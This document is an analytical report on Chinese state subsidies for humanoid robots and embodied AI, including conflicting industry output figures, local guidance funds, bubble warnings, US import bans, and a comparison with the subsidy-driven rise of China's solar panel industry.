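# Chinese State Subsidies and the Geopolitics of Humanoid Robot Supply Chains

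## Embodied AI, humanoid robots and China's industrial policy tools

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms, a head full of sensors and, usually, two legs, although some counts include models on wheels. For decades engineers built them as research projects and showpieces. In the mid-2020s Chinese firms began to make them by the thousand, and China's government backed the industry much as it had earlier backed solar panels and electric cars. Public money goes into the firms, public bodies buy many of the early machines, and cities compete to host the factories. Governments elsewhere fear that cheap Chinese robots could put their own makers out of business, and that any robot industry they build would still need Chinese motors and magnets. Most leading Chinese makers, in turn, depend on chips or software from the American company Nvidia.

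### What counts as embodied AI

Chinese officials usually speak of embodied AI, a wider category than humanoids, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. The machine can be a humanoid, a quadruped (four-legged robot), a drone, a self-driving car or an industrial arm. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) add in *Embodied AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that such a system makes its own decisions and learns from the results of its actions.

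A robot's shape does not determine its intelligence. Most of the arms in today's car plants repeat a fixed movement whether or not the part in front of them has moved. Such an arm becomes embodied AI only when software lets it react to what its cameras show. A humanoid can also fall short, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer mention robots that sit at a reception desk and wave at visitors. They treat embodied AI as a spectrum without a clear threshold. The breadth of the term makes it harder to add up subsidies for humanoids. Hubei province, for example, runs its embodied AI effort around smart vehicles from the local carmaker Dongfeng, so "embodied AI" spending there may not fund humanoids at all.

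The costly mechanical parts of a humanoid robot are at its joints. An actuator moves each powered joint. It usually combines an electric motor, a gear or screw that converts the motor's fast spin into slow, strong motion, sensors, and a drive circuit. The motors rely on rare-earth magnets, which produce a strong magnetic field for their size. A battery powers the robot, and cameras, often with lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), sense its surroundings. An edge chip, a processor carried on the robot, runs the software. In newer machines, this includes a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" into joint movements. Many of these parts already existed in electric cars. According to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, the carmaker GAC uses batteries derived from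 its cars in its GoMate robot, and XPeng's Iron robot navigates with driving algorithms.

### How large the industry is

There is no agreed global count of humanoid robots, and the published figures for 2025 differ by a factor of nearly three. TechNode (2026) reported the research firm Omdia's total, CGTN (2026) reported the International Data Corporation's (IDC), and Tom's Hardware reported Counterpoint Research's. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* covers a fourth firm, Interact Analysis. Fortune (2026) quoted the bank Barclays on China's share, and China Electronics News (2026), a Chinese trade paper, published its own tally. The lowest figure, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association.

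| Who counted | What they counted for 2025 | World total | Chinese part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, in LiveNews.co.nz | Sales of full-size humanoids (above 140 cm) for commercial and professional use | about 7,000 | not given |
| Omdia, in TechNode | Shipments | about 13,000 | top three makers all Chinese |
| Barclays, in Fortune | Shipments | more than 13,000 | about 85% |
| MERICS, from press reports | Production | not given | 12,800, about 90% |
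| Counterpoint, in Tom's Hardware | Installations | about 16,000 | almost 13,000 installed in China |
| China Electronics News | Shipments | about 17,000 | 14,400, or 84.7% |
| IDC, in CGTN | Shipments | about 18,000 | not given |
| Interact Analysis, in Inside Logistics | Production | more than 20,000 | more than 90% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what is counted. The number of robots built can differ from the number shipped, because a factory may build a robot in December and ship it in January, or keep it for testing. The IFR leaves out small machines, which excludes many robots such as Unitree's G1, one of the best-known Chinese models, which stands about 130 cm tall. It also leaves out robots sold for research and entertainment, the main uses in 2025. The rest of the disagreement is harder to explain. Omdia put the Shanghai firm AgiBot first with 5,168 robots and Unitree,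 from Hangzhou, second with 4,200. China Electronics News had Unitree first with more than 5,500 and AgiBot on just over 4,000. Because the sources disagree even on which company sold the most, their totals should be read with a wide margin of error.

On any of these counts, Chinese firms made the great majority of the world's humanoids, but their share of the market by value was much lower. China Electronics News gives China 84.7% of the units and about 53.8% of a market worth 2.88 billion yuan. If both percentages cover the same machines, the average Chinese robot sold for about 108,000 yuan and the average foreign one for about 510,000. So a headline share of 85 or 90% reflects a lead in units, many of which are small, cheap models.

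Reports of market share can also confuse sellers with buyers. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) used those data to report that Chinese vendors sold 95% of them and Chinese customers bought about 78%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) uses the same IDC release, and its 77.9% is almost certainly the buyers' share. The difference between the two percentages suggests that Chinese makers exported roughly one in six of the humanoids shipped worldwide.

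CnTechPost's *China's humanoid robot boom* (2026) cites a count by the state broadcaster CCTV of more than 140 Chinese humanoid robot makers and more than 330 models in 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, puts the number of firms at around 150. China Electronics News counts over 300 worldwide.

On 7 July, Gan Xiaobin, a deputy department director at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said that China's output of humanoid robots would exceed 100,000 units in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). That is five to eight times the 2025 figure, depending on which 2025 estimate is right. Whether the industry was on course by midyear also depends on the estimate. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three for first-half shipments. Smart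 Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a higher estimate from another Chinese industry body, which put China's shipments at more than 40,000 and its world share at 97%.

*China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (高, 2026) quotes another ministry official, Wei Wei, who in October repeated the forecast and also said that production had passed 40,000 by the end of June. Wei gave no starting date, and the figure may well be a running total that includes 2025. IDC's count of roughly 23,700 Chinese robots for the half-year and the 14,400 that China Electronics News gives for 2025 add up to about 38,000. If 40,000 is a running total, factories had to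 make more than 75,000 humanoids between July and December to meet the forecast.

These quantities are small compared with those of ordinary factory robots. MERICS compares the 12,800 humanoids with an annual Chinese output of 556,000 industrial robots, or more than forty for each humanoid. The 556,000 figure comes from an August 2025 newspaper article, so it predates the end of the year. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* reports that output grew 28% in 2025. China installed 354,000 industrial robots that year, 59% of the world total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Even 100,000 humanoids would be less than a fifth of China's industrial robot output.

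### How a Chinese subsidy campaign works

A campaign begins when the central leadership names a sector. Embodied AI first appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2025. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, then listed it among the industries of the future and called for ways to raise funding and share risk, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Naming a sector does not itself fund it, but other government bodies write their own plans within the framework of the Five-Year Plan, as the IFR explains. A provincial official can therefore spend on a listed sector and be fairly sure of doing what Beijing wants.

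Provinces and cities then compete for the firms. A city can sell a company land for a factory below the market price, press local banks to lend to it, waive part of its taxes, or give it a grant. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects, according to MERICS, and some give buyers of humanoids a discount. The tool least familiar outside China is the guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that takes stakes in firms, or in other funds that do so, to steer money to chosen industries. Suppose a city puts 100 million yuan into a robotics fund and private investors add 200 million. The fund buys shares in a start-up, often on the understanding that the start-up will open a plant in the city. If the start-up succeeds, the city has a shareholding as well as the jobs and tax revenue. If it fails, the public loss can stay hidden for years, because the money was recorded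 as an investment rather than a subsidy.

The central government tolerates this rivalry and partly designs it. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer call the method "pilot first, scale later" and trace it to the special economic zones of the 1980s, where Deng Xiaoping let cities such as Shenzhen try market reforms before the rest of the country. In embodied AI, the city of Beijing has concentrated on chips, Shanghai on components, and Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete robots, each building on companies it already had. The central government can watch what works and copy it. But it gives little detailed guidance on who should do what, so several provinces may pay for the same thing, possibly with borrowed money. Local governments took on heavy debts over the past decade to pursue national growth targets, often with little regard to returns.

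New products are usually too expensive and too clumsy for private customers, so the state also acts as a buyer. Public universities, state-owned companies and government training centres buy the early output, which gives makers revenue and a reason to build the next batch. Such purchases of humanoids have been large. National and local funds also support the industry, but their totals cover other technologies too.

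The offer of cheap land, cheap capital and a first customer draws in many firms, but few can survive on their own sales. When public money slows or prices drop too far, most close or merge, leaving a few large and very efficient firms. This consolidation can take years, because a city that owns part of a failing company has a strong reason to keep it open.

### Learning curves, overcapacity and involution

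The economic case for putting up with this waste rests on the learning curve. In many manufacturing industries unit cost has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything the industry has ever made, has doubled. That percentage is the learning rate:

unit cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

With a learning rate of 20%, a robot that costs 400,000 yuan today would cost 400,000 × 0.8⁴, or about 164,000 yuan, after four doublings of cumulative production.

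The 20% is only an illustration, but the two costs are realistic. MERICS gives 300,000 to 500,000 yuan as the average cost of an industrial humanoid in China, and cites an estimate by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, that factories would buy at 160,000 yuan. The broker reasons that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and a factory wants its money back within two years.

Cumulative output doubles quickly in a young industry. Interact Analysis estimates that the world produced more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. If another 100,000 are made in 2026, cumulative output will double about two and a half times that year, which at a 20% learning rate would cut costs by about 40%. The world's factories already have five million industrial robots, so a year's installations of a little over 600,000 add less than a fifth of a doubling. A government that wants to lower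 an industry's costs through production experience therefore gets the most for its money at the start, and a country whose firms make nine in ten of the early units gains most of that experience.

Falling prices are poor evidence that manufacturers are learning to build humanoids more cheaply. According to IDC figures reported by Koetsier, the average humanoid sold for about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 and just under $30,000 a year later. Some of that drop may come from learning, but some may come from a shift towards smaller models, or from firms selling below cost because investors or local governments cover the difference.

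Selling below cost is a symptom of overcapacity, which exists when factories can make far more than they can sell at prices that cover cost. If an industry has plants for 500,000 robots a year but only 100,000 customers willing to pay the full cost of one, each owner does better to sell at any price above the cost of parts and wages than to stand idle, because the plants are already paid for. The price therefore falls towards that level, and no owner recovers the cost of its plant. In most industries, the weaker owners would then leave the market and the price would recover. Local subsidies delay this, and the surplus goes abroad, where foreign makers without such support face the same low prices.

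People in China use the word involution (*neijuan*) for price competition so intense that almost no firm profits. Overcapacity is often the cause, but firms with full order books can also start a price war to gain market share, and a protected sole producer can have idle plants without any price war. MERICS finds that Chinese discussion of robotics already uses the word, and that an NDRC representative has publicly conceded that a crowded humanoid market could lead to overcapacity and reduce the money available for research. The industry ministry has since set up a committee to write standards for humanoids, which MERICS thinks may force some companies out of the market.

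## Competing views of where China's humanoid robot drive leads

Few people who follow the industry expect all of China's 150 or so humanoid makers to survive, but opinions differ on what will happen after the failures. Some expect China to dominate the world market, as it did in solar panels and electric cars. Others think the robots cannot yet do enough paid work to create a market worth dominating. Still others expect a crash followed by a lasting Chinese lead. Governments outside China must decide whether to shut Chinese robots out now or let their own companies and universities keep buying them.

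### The electric-car story again

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in February 2025, "Robotics is where EVs were a decade ago". Unitree sells robots, so Wang has a commercial interest in optimism about the industry.

In Europe, the comparison with the car industry serves as a warning. In an April 2026 MERICS report, Wendy Chang, Rebecca Arcesati and Altynay Junusova recall that Tesla was one strong Western company facing many Chinese carmakers with state support. The Chinese firms learned to build cars cheaply, became technically competent along the way, and are now ready to sell them around the world. Humanoid makers start with an advantage those carmakers lacked, because the car industry already makes many of their parts. They also describe how the damage could spread beyond robots. Chinese robots with German and Japanese components would make the cars and machinery that German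 and Japanese companies used to make best. China would then replace the imported components with its own, and the component makers would lose their customers too.

The paper stops short of predicting this. It says that costs would have to fall by at least half before humanoids became cost-effective, that China still relies on foreign software, and that Europe remains "very much in the game".

Humanoid robots may not follow the path of electric cars, because carmakers knew what people would do with an electric car, while nobody is sure what most humanoids are for. In *The Deployment Gap*, a commentary for the Wilson Center in Washington, Sunny Cheung (2026) answers that the Chinese state is supplying the customers as well as the money. In June 2026 the industry ministry and the agency that supervises central state-owned companies launched a campaign to put humanoids into real factories, warehouses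 and hospitals. The robots' work there produces data on how objects move and how tasks go wrong, which developers use to improve the software and the machine. Better robots are less risky for the next buyers, who then take more of them. Once a robot has proved itself at one site, officials can copy the arrangement at every similar site. Cheung expects the country that deploys useful machines and learns from them fastest to lead, even if another country has the best prototype.

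This loop depends on data making the robots better. If long hours of clumsy practice do little to improve the software, the state could keep buying robots for years without private customers starting to buy them.

Michael Sobolik draws on precedents from other industries in *Embodied AI* (2025), a memo for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. He writes that the telecoms company Huawei acquired Western intellectual property and then used state subsidies to sell its equipment at artificially low prices, and that Western governments recognised the danger only once Huawei dominated the market. He uses the drone maker DJI to show how hard such dominance is to reverse, since local police forces across the United States now oppose federal efforts to stop them buying its drones. Sobolik infers that domestic customers who depend on a supplier will lobby to keep it, and that a government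 should therefore act before those customers exist.

China could also win even if humanoids never become much of a product. In the Financial Times article *China's real robot revolution is not about humanoids*, Zijing Wu (2026) sees China's ability to scale up production and build supply chains as the challenge to the global industry.

### A boom before the product works

China's own planning agency, the NDRC, has warned of a bubble. On 27 November 2025 spokeswoman Li Chao told reporters that more than 150 companies were making very similar robots, according to Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). She said China had to stop these robots from overwhelming the market and squeezing out real research. AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025) adds that Goldman Sachs had recently warned of production growing without actual orders.

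Li spoke again on 28 August 2026, asking local governments and firms to build on their existing strengths and not to follow trends blindly, as Cheng (2026) reported in *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market*. Her complaint was that too many firms were copying one another, and she did not question the goal in either statement. In November she had also promised public money for core technology and testing sites, along with clearer rules for companies entering and leaving the market.

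Chinese engineers and analysts go further and doubt the robots' abilities. SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* carries an August 2026 Reuters investigation based on interviews with 40 people in and around the industry. Tang Wenbin, who runs the robotics company Yuanli Lingji, said at an industry panel in March, "The robots' IQ is too low," and described much of what the public sees as "dancing disguised as working". The weakness lies mainly in the robots' vision-language-action models. A robot may do a task correctly at the workstation where it trained, then fail when the lighting, camera angle or object changes. Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter *Hello China Tech*, cites industry estimates that companies have about 500,000 hours of high-quality training data and need 100 million. Zhao does not think money or production volume can close that gap quickly.

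Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter *ChinAI*, has long argued that China is slow to spread AI through its economy, and he thinks admirers of its robots mistake demonstrations for practical use. His *China’s Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Chinese outlet LatePost, whose reporters watched a robot at a bearing plant take 70 seconds to pick up one bearing and put it in a nearby bin. They judged that it would be useless in production even at ten times the speed. An investment banker told them about a robot, from a company valued at more than 20 billion yuan, that was still folding a towel after 15 minutes.

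Humanoids must also compete with machines that factories already own. Geely, a large carmaker that tested humanoids at its Ningbo plant, told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles handle all the key tasks on its working assembly line. Sacks, an analyst, told Fortune in June 2026 that factories and logistics were the most likely market for humanoids, but that many factories already have robotic arms and may not need many humanoids. Euronews (2026) quotes a European critic who would use an excavator to dig a large hole rather than give a humanoid a spade.

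These doubts weaken the comparison with solar panels and cars. Reuters points out that both were mature industries when China accelerated production. Buyers everywhere knew what a solar panel was for, and manufacturers had to make it cheaper. Humanoid makers also have to find out what their robots can reliably do.

The founder of Unitree, Wang Xingxing, shares many of the doubts. Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he thought humanoids were not ready for mass deployment but might start cleaning rooms or delivering items within one or two years. KrASIA quotes him as saying that putting robots to work in homes or factories "isn't very realistic" for now, which is why the company shows them dancing and fighting. By August 2026 Unitree's shares had risen 460% on their stock-market debut. That same week Wang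 said that robots were still years away from their "ChatGPT moment", when robot software suddenly becomes widely useful (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, 2026). Wang profits from enthusiasm about robots, so his doubts deserve more weight than the comparison with cars. The doubts and the comparison are compatible, because the comparison, taken literally, puts robots in 2035 where electric cars were in 2025, which leaves time for a crash in between.

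In *Is China’s humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, James Kynge (2026) expects that worries about Beijing's ambitions exceeding demand will last until that moment arrives. Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* reports that the general manager of GGII, a Chinese market research firm, expects the sector's first major shakeout in 2027 because funding and sales are both holding it back.

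### Waste that leaves something behind

Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, accepts most of this criticism but does not think it shows that the policy is failing. According to Reuters, she says Beijing floods a sector with subsidies, competitors and factories to "kick start the Hunger Games". She argues that firms fighting for survival learn faster than comfortable ones. In her view, nobody knows in advance which designs or companies will work, so the state funds many and lets competition sort them, with the losses being "part of the discovery mechanism".

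On this reasoning, a wave of bankruptcies is little evidence of whether the policy is working, since it would happen whether the policy succeeded or failed. The test is whether a few strong companies survive. Lee says that in other industries this method left China with a handful of globally competitive companies, after years of prices so low that almost no Chinese or foreign firm could make a profit. She also warns that overcapacity "is easy to start but hard to unwind".

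Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai who runs the research firm Baiguan, thinks the robot industry needs overproduction to generate training data. Chatbot developers could train their models on existing text, but robot developers need records of machines handling real objects, which requires large numbers of robots already in use. Robots made in excess of customer demand may therefore still be useful. Wu also says the companies all know that commercial success is far off and are raising as much money as they can to survive when the bubble bursts.

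China's parts suppliers may be the most lasting result of its humanoid robot drive. Some of the analysts in the Reuters investigation expect the country's supply chain to survive even if many robot makers go bankrupt, in which case foreign companies would keep buying Chinese components. Teams in one small field, robot football, already rely on complete Chinese robots. At RoboCup, an international competition held in South Korea in July 2026, almost all the teams used Chinese humanoids, according to a manager at a South Korean robot maker. In earlier years teams had brought their own.

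The claim about data is weaker. LatePost found training centres where robots stood idle and the recordings had no buyers, and one centre had resold some of its robots to schools. A parts maker that loses its robot customers may still sell to the car industry, but recordings from one robot may be of little use for another with different hands and joints. MERICS notes that the industry has few common standards that would let firms share them.

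### Whether to keep Chinese robots out

Sobolik wants the United States to exclude Chinese robots before companies come to rely on them. He would ban their purchase and use, then stop American robot makers from buying Chinese parts, beginning with sensors and actuators because he thinks these are easier to replace than batteries. He is as worried about the parts as about the robots. Many factories use sensor readings to decide when a machine needs repair, and a sabotaged sensor could feed them false readings for years. He also wants Washington to work with Japan and Germany to restrict China's access to precision screws and sensors, which Western and Japanese firms still lead in making.

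The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made a similar argument for Europe in March. It said a country that dominated robot exports could build in hidden access or a remote off-switch, and could refuse to sell to countries outside its political camp. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) reports that the US administration gave spying and remote takeover as its reasons for barring new foreign-made robots in July 2026. It adds that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor in a Unitree product the year before.

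Opponents of exclusion reply that neither country can build these machines alone. Paul Triolo, an analyst of US–China technology competition, made this case in Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China's Humanoid Robotics Moment* after visiting Chinese robot makers in March 2026. American companies need Chinese magnets, actuators and gears to produce humanoids in volume, and many Chinese companies run their robots on Nvidia's Jetson edge chips. Triolo calls American fears of Chinese dominance "at best premature", given how few proven uses the robots have, and wants Washington to encourage Chinese robot firms to invest in the United States. Most of his conversations were off the record, so readers cannot check much of what he heard. Wang made a similar case at a July 2025 press event covered by TMTPost, pairing Chinese manufacturing with American software.

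Excluding Chinese robots also hinders American research. Unitree's basic humanoids sold for about $6,000 in China in late 2025, according to The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025), and American AI laboratories, universities and start-ups had been buying its robots to test their own software. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) lists Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia among the customers of RoboStore, Unitree's main North American distributor. A laboratory that has to pay several times as much for each robot will run fewer experiments, and those experiments improve software, where the United States is strongest. Ding calls the ban counterproductive. Fortune reported in July that the ban could interfere with joint projects, and quoted Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that protectionism would only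 hurt American companies and consumers.

Sobolik and Triolo both think the industry is young, and both say the United States depends heavily on Chinese parts. Sobolik argues that separating from China is cheapest at this stage, but Triolo sees no reason for alarm about a technology whose makers are still looking for customers. They disagree mainly over whether the United States can replace the Chinese parts at a bearable cost. Sobolik admits that Washington would struggle to carry out several of his proposals while China controls rare earths.

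Cheung wants the American government to be an early customer for robots, buying them for dangerous jobs such as handling hazardous materials or maintaining nuclear sites. He thinks it should not insist on humanoids, and he wants a supply chain shared with allies.

### The factual questions in dispute

Much of this argument would narrow if the parties could agree on five questions of fact.

Analysts disagree about whether subsidies caused China's earlier successes. Sobolik believes they did, at least for Huawei. If he is right, similar funding should produce a similar result in robots, and other governments will have to match it or block the imports. The MERICS report gives part of the credit to China's industrial base. Those who see a premature boom would expect the history to show that subsidies sped up products that already worked, which would make those successes a poor guide to humanoids.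 Lee credits competition between subsidised firms, so she would expect many failures before each success. Triolo attributes much of the humanoid makers' early progress to the overlap between the car and robot supply chains. If that overlap is the main cause, Chinese robots would stay cheap even after Beijing ended its subsidies, and a tariff designed to offset them would not close the price gap.

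A learning curve describes cost, but it does not show whether making more robots also makes them more capable. Cheung and Robert Wu expect that it will. Zhao doubts that it can happen soon, but the answer depends heavily on how much usable data each robot records, a figure missing from the estimates Zhao cites. The shortfall is 99.5 million hours of data, or 995 hours for each of the 100,000 robots Beijing hopes to build in 2026. If every robot recorded one usable hour a day, the industry would have its data in under three years. At one usable hour a week, it would need about 19 years. The yield so far looks low. At a state-funded centre that Reuters visited in Liuzhou, a novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced one might get one in 50. If Cheung is right, private companies should begin reordering robots at full price within a few years. If Zhao is right,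 robots will get cheaper while private orders stay within a few niches, mostly dangerous or repetitive work. Lee's account fits a long slump in prices that ends with a few capable firms.

Analysts disagree about whether China or the West has more power to cut off the other's supply of parts. Sobolik thinks the West can still deny China important parts, but not for long. Triolo thinks China has the advantage in everything mechanical, so a complete break would stop American production lines first. MERICS lists screws among China's weaknesses because one German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws for precise positioning. Triolo lists planetary roller screws, a related part for heavy loads, among America's dependencies. Both could be right, since these are different products. The views of Lee and the analysts who expect the parts suppliers to survive imply that China's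 control over parts would tighten even during a wave of bankruptcies. For those who doubt that humanoids will find a market, control over these parts matters mainly to the other industries that use them.

Sobolik expects a lasting ban on Chinese parts to create alternatives, because other suppliers would know they will have customers. RoboStore's new plan to build its own robots on Long Island is an early sign in his favour, though it is still far from a competitive product. Cheung's reasoning suggests that a ban will achieve little unless someone also places large orders. He points to the US government's 2025 deal with the rare-earth company MP Materials, which combined investment with a ten-year minimum price and a promise to buy its magnets. Triolo and Ding would expect a ban to raise costs and slow research. If the sceptics are right about the robots, protected American makers would face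 the same shortage of paying customers as Chinese ones, with fewer state buyers to support them.

Military strength gets the least attention in these forecasts. Sobolik cites Chinese researchers who argued in 2023 that a single attacking humanoid achieves little but a large group could achieve a great deal. If so, factories that make humanoids cheaply by the thousand are already a military asset. MERICS predicts, more modestly, that Chinese robot companies will find it harder to avoid work for the army and police. Tang's diagnosis suggests otherwise, since a robot that fails when the lighting changes would be of little use in a fight, however many of them a country owned. By Lee's reasoning, the military gain would come from the surviving suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries, which can also go into drones and quadrupeds. Triolo, the least alarmed of them, still expects that possible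 military uses could lead Washington to look harder at the Nvidia chips inside Chinese robots.

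## What subsidies did to the solar panel market

In 2005 producers based in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Germany, Japan and the United States, shipped 80% of the world's solar panels. By 2023 their share was under 10% and Chinese firms had more than 90%, according to the OECD. Solar panels are a good test of whether subsidies caused China's earlier successes, because economists have compared Chinese cities that subsidised panel makers with those that did not.

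China's lead is even larger in the stages of production before the finished panel, or module. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* gives 2024 figures from the Chinese industry association.

| Stage | What factories make | China's share of world output, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Purified silicon | 93.2% |
| Wafers | Thin slices of silicon | 96.6% |
| Cells | Wafers treated to turn light into current | 92.3% |
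| Modules | Cells wired together into a panel | 86.4% |

The module share is probably lower because it leaves out panels that Chinese companies make in countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia.

### Foreign buyers and local lenders

Early demand came from Europe. In 2000, a German law guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed, generous price for their electricity for twenty years, and other European countries adopted similar schemes. Private buyers therefore knew what a panel would earn them.

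Nahm (2023) argues that China's solar industry began as an export business, driven mainly by provincial and city investment in factories. The city of Wuxi backed Suntech, and Xinyu backed LDK. After Beijing named solar a strategic industry, local officials could also arrange cheap loans from state-owned banks. According to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), China's share of world solar cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, while the world market grew eighteen-fold.

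By 2010 the big Chinese makers had borrowed heavily to expand and were exporting 90% of their output. European governments cut their solar subsidies during the eurozone crisis of 2011. In 2012 the United States imposed anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices, and the EU opened its own investigations. Hundreds of Chinese solar firms stopped operating, and Suntech and LDK collapsed in 2013. Jenny Chase, a solar analyst at BloombergNEF, told Shi, a writer for a Beijing business school, that hundreds of Chinese companies had tried to make polysilicon between 2006 and 2012 and the vast majority went bankrupt. Two of the survivors, Tongwei and Daqo, are among today's largest producers.

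Beijing rescued the industry by creating demand at home, setting high targets for installing panels in China. It also settled its dispute with the EU through a deal on minimum prices, which the EU let lapse in 2018. In 2023 China installed 217 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels, about as much as the rest of the world combined.

Between 2004 and 2019, the world price of a solar panel fell by 91%, and installed capacity grew 173-fold, or about 7.4 doublings. Using installed capacity as a stand-in for cumulative output, this implies a learning rate of roughly 28%, meaning that the price fell by that percentage with each doubling. Swanson's law, an old industry rule of thumb, puts the rate at 20%. Both rates are based on prices, so they do not measure learning alone. They also do not show why output doubled so often, or whether it would have done so without subsidies.

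### What the city subsidies caused

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope*, tried to separate the effect of the subsidies from growth that would have happened anyway. They searched a database of Chinese regulations and found 78 city policies that gave a figure for solar support. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 city-regions had adopted at least one. Some policies paid people to install panels, others paid firms to make them, and a few also paid for research. The economists then traced 1,718 solar manufacturers to their home cities and added up each city's patents, firms, revenue, production capacity and exports.

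Cities with promising solar companies are more likely to offer subsidies, so a simple comparison of subsidised and unsubsidised cities would mislead. The researchers instead used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For the cities that began subsidising solar each year, they built a comparison group from cities that never did, weighted so that its solar industry had followed the same path beforehand. They took any gap that opened after the subsidy began as their estimate of its effect.

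On average, a subsidy raised patenting by a city's solar firms by 64%, from about 13 patents a year to 21 or 22. The gain grew with time and was still there 13 years later. The kind of subsidy mattered a great deal:

| What the city paid for | Solar patents | Number of solar firms | Solar revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing panels | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Making panels | 2.4 times as many | 1.5 times as many | 5.9 times as much |
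| Making panels and research | 2.9 times as many | 1.5 times as many | 12 times as much |

Production capacity and exports followed the same order. These multiples are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates, and the revenue figures are very rough because many cities started with almost no solar industry. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. For subsidies to panel making, the 95% confidence interval for revenue runs from 1.8 times to nearly 20 times.

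Installation subsidies reduced local air pollution but did little for local manufacturers, because the panels could come from any city. Germany's payments could likewise go toward panels made abroad, and some of that money supported factories in Wuxi.

The gain in patents was about as large when the economists weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. This check matters because Chinese patents are easy to obtain, so a rise in their number alone might mean little. Subsidies for making panels also led to more patents on production methods, which is some evidence that firms learned by manufacturing.

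In July 2026 Banares-Sanchez and colleagues reported that when a city subsidised solar, patents in adjacent cities rose by roughly 45%, and their solar revenue rose too. This suggests that subsidised cities did not grow by taking business from their neighbours. To estimate the national effect, the researchers modelled all 358 city economies, with the rest of the world as an export market. In the model without subsidies, Chinese solar revenue still grows by about 270% between 2006 and 2020, mostly because of rising demand for energy at home and abroad, but prices fall by a quarter instead of half. By this estimate, local subsidies explain about half of the price fall, 45% of the growth in innovation and 38% of the growth in revenue.

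The economists also estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 counting avoided carbon emissions. Spending the same money mainly on research would have returned $5.24. The $1.65 is probably too high. The economists count the industry's extra revenue as a benefit because firms spend most of it on Chinese workers and materials, but many of those workers and materials would otherwise have been employed elsewhere. The data also stop in 2020, before the heavy losses of recent years. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues warn that older industries may offer less to learn, and they leave open whether foreign solar industries lost more than they gained.

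Researchers disagree about how much state support Chinese firms receive. The OECD ranks solar as the most subsidised of 15 industries, with subsidies worth 3.2% of firms' revenue between 2005 and 2024, against an average of 0.9%. Zhu and Guo (2026), in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, reply that China's new industries increasingly pay for growth with their own cash and by selling shares. They studied more than 5,300 listed companies across the economy, so their result may not hold for solar, where most of the big manufacturers have no profits to reinvest. Their case is stronger on costs, since energy and labour make up 65% of the cost gap in polysilicon and wafers, according to the International Energy Agency's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. A tariff that only cancelled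 out the subsidies would leave much of that gap in place.

### The glut of the 2020s

In 2020 China promised to cut its carbon emissions to net zero by 2060, and local governments again offered solar firms land, tax breaks and finance. By 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as were being installed. Installations reached nearly 700 GW in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS* (2026), but keeping the existing factories busy would take about 1,000 GW a year.

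Module prices fell by half in 2023 and by another quarter in 2024. Polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 in 2023, then by a further 40% the next year. The Chinese market also shrank, with 111 GW installed in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same period of 2025, according to 魏 (2026) in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That comparison exaggerates the slump, because developers raised the 2025 figure by hurrying to connect projects before new electricity pricing rules began that June. Installations in the third quarter of 2026 were 38% higher than a year earlier.

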